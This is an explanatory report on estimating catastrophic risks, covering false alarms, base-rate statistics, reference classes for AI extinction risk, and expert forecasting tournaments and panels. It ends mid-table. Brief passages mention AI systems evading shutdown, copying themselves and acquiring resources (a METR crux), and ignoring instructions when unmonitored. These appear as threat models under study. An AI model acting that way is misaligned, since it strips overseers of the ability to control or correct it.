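| No government acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in meat, which prevent botulism |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

A precaution can be worth taking even if the danger never arrives. In January 1976 a new swine flu virus broke out among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the program over reports of a rare nerve disease, and the epidemic never came. But the 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented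 a loss of that size, it was worth $135 million as long as the probability of an epidemic was above 3.5%, ignoring side effects. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, which might have been even better.

Hansen and Tickner's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards. They classed 64 cases as real, disputed or false, and the share of false alarms among these could be from 6% to 56%, depending on how the disputed cases turn out. They also left out the vaccine scare because no government restricted the vaccine, although frightened British parents stopped having their children vaccinated.

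The cases are not a random sample either. Most came from a few books by critics of regulation, who chose famous examples. A harmless chemical that regulators quietly restricted decades ago probably wouldn't appear, partly because scientists have little reason to keep studying a product nobody sells. The agency's missed hazards came from a separate hand-picked selection, so comparing the two counts doesn't give a rate. A risk can also be real but too small to justify the rule against it. The review does show that most of the critics' examples were doubtful, even though they had good reason to choose strong ones.

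Leaded gasoline is an example of a missed hazard. Researchers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stops engines from knocking. Three years later, five workers making it at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. At a government conference in 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead from exhaust would poison the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before anyone noticed. A government committee examined 252 men, found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further study. Industry paid for most of that research over the next four decades. The United States began removing lead from gasoline in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. In 2022, Michael McFarland and his colleagues estimated that leaded gasoline had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points.

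In 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus might spread cancer. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous, and to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the researchers it funded. Its scientists then put the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into gut bacteria, fed the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The agency began relaxing the rules in 1979, and by 1982 engineered bacteria were making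 insulin for people with diabetes.

The fear that ordinary gene splicing would start epidemics now looks excessive. But the meeting's participants set aside deliberate misuse, and scientists later used genetic engineering to make the enhanced bird flu viruses. Hansen and Tickner's list omits recombinant DNA, another sign that it misses some false alarms.

The mistake about lead lasted much longer than the mistake about Berg's fear, even though Henderson could point to dead workers and Berg had only a hypothesis. Biologists could test Berg's fear in mice within a few years, and they had a reason to do so because they wanted the restrictions lifted. The companies best placed to study lead had a reason not to find harm. AI companies are in a similar position, since they do much of the research on the safety of their own products.

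### Events that have never happened

None of this gives a probability for a disaster that has never happened. If the chance of disaster is p each time, the chance of getting through n cases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that the record leaves reasonably plausible is the one that makes this 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an event has not occurred in 300 cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability is about 1% per case. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is roughly three divided by the number of cases. Lipsitch and Inglesby used it for laboratory infections.

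An upper bound is not an estimate. To get one, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace started from the assumption that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. He then weighted each value by how well it fits the record. With s events in n cases, the average comes to

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

which is known as the rule of succession. For no events in 300 cases it gives 1 in 302, or 0.33%.

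The rule works badly for a short record. A brand-new technology has an n of 0, so the chance of disaster in its first year would be 1 in 2. Counting in months instead of years raises the chance of at least one disaster in that year to 12 in 13, or 92%, even though nothing about the technology has changed.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zachary Freitas-Groff applied a variant of Laplace's rule to inventions that people at the time could plausibly have feared would wipe out humanity. The variant starts with more weight on probabilities near 0 and 1. If none of n such inventions has caused extinction, it gives a probability of 1/(2 + 2n) that the next one will. Counting inventions separately gave an n of about 81, and counting broad categories gave about nine. A third method, based on the share of today's emerging technologies that people call extinction risks, gave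 about seven.

| Cases without the event | Laplace's rule | Freitas-Groff's formula | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11% | 6.3% | 35% |
| 9 | 9.1% | 5.0% | 28% |
| 81 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 0.33% | 0.17% | 1.0% |

The table shows that a handful of safe inventions is compatible with a high risk from the next one. The zero base rate of human extinction, which critics of AI forecasts sometimes cite, is therefore only weak evidence against such a risk. But the estimates in the top rows come mostly from the starting assumption that extinction is as likely as not. Freitas-Groff suggests treating them as upper limits, because they leave out everything else people know, including how hard it is to kill everyone.

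### What survivors can't observe

Anyone who counts past catastrophes has survived them, which can make the record look too safe. Take 1,000 planets, each with a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone nine times out of ten. The catastrophe happens on 100 of them and leaves survivors on ten. Together with the 900 lucky planets, that makes 910 with people on them, of which only 1.1% have the catastrophe in their past. The survivors' records understate the risk by a factor of nine. In general the factor is

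(1 − QP) / (1 − Q)

where P is the probability of the catastrophe and Q the chance that it leaves nobody to record it. If Q is 10% instead of 90%, the factor falls to 1.1. For reactor accidents or lead poisoning, Q is practically zero and there is nothing to correct.

Humanity's survival seems to be some evidence of safety, although some people say it is none because nobody could have observed anything else. Suppose 1,000 planets face a 50% chance of extinction every decade and another 1,000 face a 0.1% chance. After five decades, about 31 of the dangerous planets and 995 of the safe ones still have people. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet they live on should be about 97% sure it is a safe one. Philosophers dispute whether one can reason this way about a single planet, but Teruji Thomas argues in "Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow" (2024) that the historical record needs no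 special correction.

The bias from selection effects is probably small for natural risks. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used humanity's 200,000 years of survival to calculate in 2019 that the chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000 per year. They found that plausible selection effects would not change this estimate much. Their result is reassuring about asteroids and volcanoes, but it has little bearing on AI systems more capable than people, because there is no record of humans surviving alongside such systems.

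### Mammoths, birds and recalled cars

Without a direct record, Freitas-Groff collected several classes of events that might resemble the arrival of such a system, and used each to estimate the chance that it causes human extinction within 50 years:

| Comparison | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
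| Threatening inventions | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Products with serious defects | 1 in 5 billion | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Other extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

Freitas-Groff also tried extrapolating from accidents with existing AI, but thought the result uninformative because so few of them had killed anyone.

The species class has the widest range. About half the species of large land animals, and 67% of the genera (groups of related species), died out after humans arrived. But the other great apes caused no such extinctions. Dividing 50% by the eight living species of great ape gives 6.25% for an average ape, and dividing it by the 450 species of primate gives 0.11% for an average primate. The same extinctions therefore support an estimate of 50%, 6% or 0.1%, depending on whether one compares AI to humans, great apes or primates. Invasive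 mammals also give low figures. Introducing one predator adds about 0.6% to a bird species' chance of extinction, and introducing a herbivore adds nothing.

Scientists still argue about how many of the large animals died from hunting and how many from a changing climate, but the pattern of extinctions suggests that humans mattered a lot. In the Americas and Australia, where people arrived suddenly, 62% to 80% of the large animals disappeared, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff sees a parallel with AI that improves too suddenly for people to adapt.

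The arithmetic mean for the species class is almost 13 times the geometric mean. A more detailed part of the survey gives slightly different figures, with a ninefold gap. Across all the classes, the arithmetic mean is 3.75% and the geometric mean is 0.03%, a difference of more than a hundredfold. The arithmetic mean is the right one here, as it was for two conflicting theories of a dangerous technology, provided the weights reflect how likely each comparison is to be a good guide. The geometric mean also becomes zero if any single figure is zero, so Freitas-Groff had to replace the zeros with the next-lowest figure.

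But choosing the right average only moves the argument to the weights. Someone who gives 90% of the weight to the 81 inventions and 10% to the arrival of humans gets

0.9 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.5%

With only 1% of the weight on the arrival of humans, the answer is 1.1%.

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. Every event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the rates don't show which class to use. The 19th-century logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. To decide whether an Englishman with tuberculosis should go, one could look at records of other Englishmen with tuberculosis who went there, but there are no matching past cases for AI more capable than people.

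Skeptics say that such forecasting ends in "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps offering its favorite comparison. Freitas-Groff replies that it still shows what one has to believe to reach a given number. Of the classes that seem at all relevant, only the animals that humans wiped out support an extinction risk well above 20%, and getting below 1 in 10,000 takes a fairly selective choice of classes. These bounds are useful, but most of the views people hold fall between them.

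### Electricity or a new species

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the best comparisons for AI are electricity and the internet. A new capability changes the economy only after companies turn it into products and people reorganize their work around it, and each step takes time. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. Narayanan reports a similar gap for AI in slides of the same title. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

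On this view, AI is a tool that people can keep under control, and society will have time to notice problems and fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They still expect its effects to be large, and compare it to the Industrial Revolution. A normal technology can also be dangerous. Leaded gasoline was one, and slow adoption didn't help people who failed to look for the harm.

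The comparison with past technologies fails if AI can act on its own. A power station can malfunction, but it can't design a better power station or look for ways around the people trying to shut it down. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 458* that an AI system may soon be smart enough to develop its own successor, starting a cycle known as recursive self-improvement.

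The two sides have moved closer on this point. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. This condition makes the claim easier to defend but less reassuring, because many of the people most worried about AI expect a discontinuity. Someone who argues from the history of electricity that catastrophe is unlikely now needs separate evidence that no discontinuity is coming.

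The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. More code doesn't mean proportionally more progress, but this is a very fast change in how people work compared with the electrification of factories. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, distinguish tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, from open-ended research. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents. These were early results, and developers have since released stronger models.

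The slow spread of electricity seems a good guide to how quickly AI will change most jobs, but a poor guide to the chance of a disaster. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) makes clear that slow adoption is an argument about jobs. For misuse, it relies on resilience, meaning many separate defenses spread across society. An attacker needs only one copy of a capable model and doesn't have to wait for banks and hospitals to reorganize. AI self-improvement needs only a few AI companies to change how they work, and those companies are among the fastest adopters.

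Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models. If reviewers start accepting the agents' papers, the comparison with earlier inventions will deserve less weight and the comparison with the arrival of humans will deserve more. In the weighted average above, each percentage point of weight shifted this way adds about half a percentage point to the estimated risk of extinction.

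## The 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk

How much weight the arrival of humans deserves, compared with the arrival of electricity, is a matter of judgement. Until recently, anyone who wanted such judgements in numbers had to rely mostly on individuals. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over the following century in a 2020 book, *The Precipice*. (An existential catastrophe kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's potential.)

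The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helps run, held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, generalists who had been unusually accurate in Tetlock's earlier contests on questions such as who would win a foreign election. The rest were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers.

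Ezra Karger, an economist and one of the organizers, explains the procedure in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made forecasts in private. Experts and superforecasters then worked in separate teams, later in mixed teams, and finally saw what other teams had concluded. They could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them. Teammates voted for the most useful explanations, and the people who wrote the winning ones received cash.

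The organizers spent about six months on definitions, because people who talk about AI risk may mean anything from annoyance to extinction. They defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

### Paying for forecasts about 2100

Forecasting contests usually reward people whose forecasts come true, but participants would have to wait decades to be rewarded for a forecast about 2100, and no one could be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction. For questions about dates after 2030, the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and they earned more if those predictions were close.

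The idea is that if the other forecasters are thinking carefully, the best way to guess their answer is to work out the right one. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) recommends such measures as a supplement where ordinary scores arrive too late. Researchers had already used the method to forecast the effects of Covid-19 policies, and the forecasts were as good as those from ordinary scoring.

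The scoring method also rewards people for knowing their colleagues. Rose Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with the institute, points out that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other. Both groups predicted the experts' forecasts equally well.

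The best fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the best fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%, both far below their groups' medians. But that fifth of the experts was only five people. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. This doesn't show that they misjudged AI itself.

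### Eight times the risk

The median forecasts for AI were:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Experts and superforecasters both gave about a 0.004% chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where there is a long record. The experts were gloomier about events without such a record, and people who feared AI more also tended to fear nuclear war and engineered diseases more.

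Months of discussion changed the forecasts little. The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the experts' fell from 6% to 3%. This roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times as high, down from twelve. Karger put little weight on the change, since news during the tournament could also have caused it. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which may have affected the comparison.

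Some of the discussion was poor. The blog Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought the organizers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. Karger remembered an expert citing Ord's book and a superforecaster answering that it was just one philosopher's opinion.

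The experts were not a random sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement consider extinction risks a priority. That probably raised the experts' risk estimates, though Karger thought the most worried experts might have been too busy to take part. Three superforecasters told Karger they weren't taking part because they didn't think the risks were real.

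### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The organizers also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. They then showed people the probabilities of some rare events and asked again, and the median fell to 1 in 30 million. With 8 billion people alive, the first estimate implies 160 million expected deaths and the second about 270.

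Most people rarely deal with one-in-a-million chances, so a few reference points might help them estimate such risks. Karger tried this on Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, who first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the guess to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000.

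But people can also take their answers from the reference points. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. They apparently meant "very unlikely" and picked whatever number seemed to express it. Asking for odds instead of percentages in the second survey may also have affected the answers. So 1 in 30 million is hardly better evidence about AI than 2% was.

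One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, and among experts, most of whom had settled views. That seems likely, but nobody had tested it by the time of Karger's interview. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would change the estimates by a factor of 600.

### Combining five forecasts

The way an organizer combines forecasts can matter as much as the forecasts themselves. Suppose five people give 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 30%. The mean is

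(0.01 + 0.1 + 1 + 10 + 30) / 5 ≈ 8.2%

The median, the middle forecast, is 1%, and the geometric mean is about 0.8%. Changing one person's answer shows what each method is sensitive to:

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 8.2% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Highest raised from 30% to 90% | 20.2% | 1% | 1.0% |
| Lowest cut from 0.01% to 1 in a billion | 8.2% | 1% | 0.08% |

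One good reason to report the median forecast, as the tournament did, is that a single extreme forecast can't move it. A single very high forecast can more than double the mean, and a single extremely low one can cut the geometric mean to a tenth.

The median is less suitable for calculating expected harm. If the five forecasters hold different theories, and each theory is equally likely to be right, the probability to use is the mean of their forecasts, for the same reason as with two conflicting theories of a dangerous technology. If they are making random errors in reading the same evidence, the median may be closer to the truth. The disagreement about AI looks more like a conflict between theories. But the mean counts every forecaster equally, which gives too much weight to an argument that several of them repeat.

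The experts' median estimate was 3%, but their individual estimates varied widely. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reports that a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Their mean must therefore have been at least about 3.8%, and was probably much higher.

### The forecasts that came due by 2025

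By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
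| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups had expected slower progress in AI, and the superforecasters were further off. But both expected climate technology to improve faster than it did, and there the experts were further off. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. So the experts' better results on AI may partly reflect a general belief that technology moves fast.

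Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

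There is little evidence that Tetlock's superforecasters predict better than specialists, despite their reputation for doing so. If they did, that would be a reason to prefer their lower estimates of AI risk. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the research, found surprisingly few studies of the question, and in the best of them forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well.

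The organizers had hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but they found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, from AI or anything else. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that waiting until 2100 won't settle the matter either. If someone thinks 3% and 0.38% are equally likely to be the right figure, seeing humanity survive should raise their confidence in the lower one only from 50% to 50.7%.

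### Faster progress and higher risk

Forecasters in a later survey did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, forecasters predicted a score of 40%, and the best models reached 40.7%. The clearest miss was on a test of computer hacking, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

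Since the tournament's superforecasters had underestimated AI progress so badly, it is tempting to conclude that they must have underestimated the danger as well. But the chance of extinction from very advanced AI depends on two things:

P(extinction) = P(advanced AI arrives in time) × P(extinction if it arrives)

The benchmark results bear mainly on the first factor. A survey after the tournament addressed the second by asking participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. AGI here means AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labor entirely. Under that assumption, the median probability of extinction rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts.

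On these numbers, even a superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would raise their estimate of the risk only about fourfold, leaving it well below the experts' estimate. Most of the disagreement is about what happens after AGI arrives. People who were very worried about AI and people who weren't had also made similar forecasts of short-run progress, so the surprises count against both groups.

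This defense has limits. "By 2070" covers arrival in 2028 as well as in 2069, and an early arrival leaves less time to learn how to control the systems. The superforecasters' errors about progress also give some reason to doubt their understanding of AI in general. But the better test of their second factor is how advanced systems behave, particularly whether they follow instructions when nobody is monitoring them.

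### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute held a longer discussion among fewer people, which it called an adversarial collaboration. It recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

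The skeptics initially put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. The worried group went from 25% to 20%, and many of those who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the discussion. The organizers chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the size of the gap shows little about opinion in general.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since each side could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years also explained little of it. The organizers looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer to the best cruxes would narrow the gap between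 the two sides' forecasts by only about 1 percentage point on average.

The skeptics' numbers show why. They gave METR's finding a 1% chance, and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. For their beliefs to be consistent, the estimates after each possible answer have to average out to the one they hold now:

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x* = 0.1%, so *x* ≈ 0.09%

They would therefore almost certainly end up at 0.09% instead of 0.1%. They don't expect a finding that would alarm them, so the possibility of one does little to narrow the gap in advance.

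The two sides agreed more about the distant future. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, of a disaster within the next thousand years, counting a wider range of disasters that included huge falls in population or well-being. They also gave similar chances, 90% and 88% respectively, that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median year in which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 for the skeptics and 2045 for the worried group.

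These dates reflected a difference in outlook. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group started from a different comparison class, the animals that died out after humans arrived. Anyone who cites the skeptics' 0.12% as reassurance should also mention the 30%. Many of the skeptics considered their own estimates worryingly high.

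### Too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor call the tournament the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of its kind, but think governments should ignore its estimates of extinction risk. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a probability can be justified in only three ways.

An inductive estimate is based on past cases, as when an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor say that human extinction from AI has no suitable reference class, because neither the extinction of mammoths nor the Industrial Revolution helps predict whether people will lose control of superintelligent AI.

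A deductive estimate comes from a theory. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed and using physics to work out roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause a global disaster. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call guesses. The 75th-percentile probability among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile probability among superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use track records to decide whose guess to trust, because no one could tell from a track record who exaggerates tiny risks.

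One thought experiment compares a forecaster who always knows the true probability with another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. Each forecasts a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A common scoring rule uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Under this rule, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored higher.

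The example makes the problem look worse than it is. If both people answer the same questions, luck affects them in much the same way. If all the questions are also about events with true probabilities below 1%, the better forecaster gains about ε/4 per question on average, where ε is the 1% floor, and the variance of that gain is also about ε/4. The number of questions needed is then roughly

1.645² × 4/ε ≈ 1,080

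where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that gives 95% confidence. Karger's colleagues have started testing people on rare events with known frequencies, and a thousand such questions is a feasible number. What nobody can test is whether a person who is good at estimating deaths from lightning is also good at estimating deaths from AI. On that point Narayanan and Kapoor seem right.

Molly Hickman, who had worked on the tournament and later joined the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people make forecasts about AI whether or not they use numbers. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one. Hickman also thought it useful to track how estimates change. In the ten weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Metaculus forecasters raised the chance of an invasion from 34% to 70%, while newspapers printed confident articles on both sides. This example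 is a good argument for forecasting wars, which have happened many times, but a weaker one for forecasting extinction.

Hickman's other example is more useful, partly because it contains a mistake. One person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 in a million, but would raise it to 1 in 1,000 if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, an event they consider 1% likely. Those numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of learning that the risk is 1 in 1,000 already makes it at least 1 in 100,000. Readers can find the error only because the person gave numbers instead of just saying "very unlikely".

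The most serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's position is that choosing to do nothing also assumes some probability of harm. They write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. As one reader of the essay objected, anyone as uncertain about the risk as they are can't be confident of this either. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people, which is a reasonable principle for a free society, but it doesn't reduce the risk of inaction.

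Karger suggests checking whether a decision changes when one switches from the superforecasters' number to the experts'. The deaths of 8 billion people, at the American value of $14.2 million each, would be a loss of about $114 quadrillion. (That is very rough, since most countries use much lower values, and it ignores when the deaths would happen.) Take a precaution that removes a hundredth of the risk, for instance by cutting it from 3% to 2.97%:

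| Cost of the precaution | Worth paying if the risk is above | At 0.38% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 1 in 57,000 | Yes | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 0.09% | Yes | Yes |
| $10 trillion | 0.9% | No | Yes |
| $100 trillion | 9% | No | No |

A $20 billion precaution would be worth its cost on either the superforecasters' or the experts' estimate of the risk, though not on the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million. Whether a $10 trillion precaution is worth it depends on whether the superforecasters or the experts are right. Slowing AI down could easily cost that much if it delayed large economic gains, so an unreliable probability is a bigger problem when deciding whether to slow AI down than when deciding whether to fund more safety research.

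When the organizers asked participants how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential catastrophes, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to preventing those caused by AI.

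## Expert panels of 2025 and 2026 on AI's risks and benefits

Most of the questions in the 2022 tournament were about dangers, and it ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month and has asked them about AI's benefits as well as its risks.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts who answered at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel's organizers looked for people whom governments would be likely to consult, such as the most-cited AI researchers, and they reward accurate forecasts. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

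People who worry about AI may be more willing to take part in such surveys. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI companies made up 18% of the invited group but 8% of the respondents. The institute reweighted the answers to match the invited group, and the results hardly changed. Weighting can't correct for unrecorded traits, but this panel is probably closer to a cross-section of the field than the tournament's experts were.

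### Slow and rapid progress

Many of LEAP's questions ask for conditional forecasts, which assume slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher, but scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at most mental and physical tasks.

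LEAP's first report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the survey had asked something else: what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose "rapid progress", at the end of 2030, as the best description of what had happened. A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Take an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 5% chance, and who expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is

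0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%

Another expert might think rapid progress has a 30% chance and expect those shares to be 70% and 3%. That also comes to 23%.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025) pointed out the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, and the institute corrected its wording within two weeks. One of the report's authors defended the indirect question because the institute can reward accurate predictions of a vote. A direct forecast would be harder to score, since people may still disagree in 2030 about how rapid progress was.

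Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario requires a lot of progress, and that the lack of a slower option could push answers upward. The author replied that panelists could choose "slow" as the nearest match for anything less, and that some of them thought AI had already reached that level. AI therefore still improves in the "slow" scenario. Comparing the two scenarios also leaves out any good or harm that AI does in both.

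### The risk forecasts

LEAP's ninth survey ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years:

| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

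Forecasters plausibly explained the difference by saying that faster progress leaves governments and everyone else less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

Anyone who wants a single figure from the table needs the probability of rapid progress, so the reporting error mattered. If *r* is that probability, and anything less than rapid progress counts as slow, the chance of catastrophe by 2050 is

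*r* × 5% + (1 − *r*) × 1%

The two experts who both answered 23% would get 1.2% and 2.2%.

Survey respondents also considered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and members of the public at 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

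AI might reduce other dangers, for example by helping to stop pandemics, but the experts don't seem to expect much of this. Under rapid progress, they put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, of which AI accounts for 10 points. Under slow progress, AI accounts for 2 points and about 30% of the total, which implies a total of nearly 7%. Either way, the other causes come to about 5%. (This is rough, because the figures are medians of separate answers.)

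### The benefit forecasts

The tenth survey, from June 16 to July 7, 2026, asked about benefits. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports these median forecasts from the experts:

| Measure | Recent level | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
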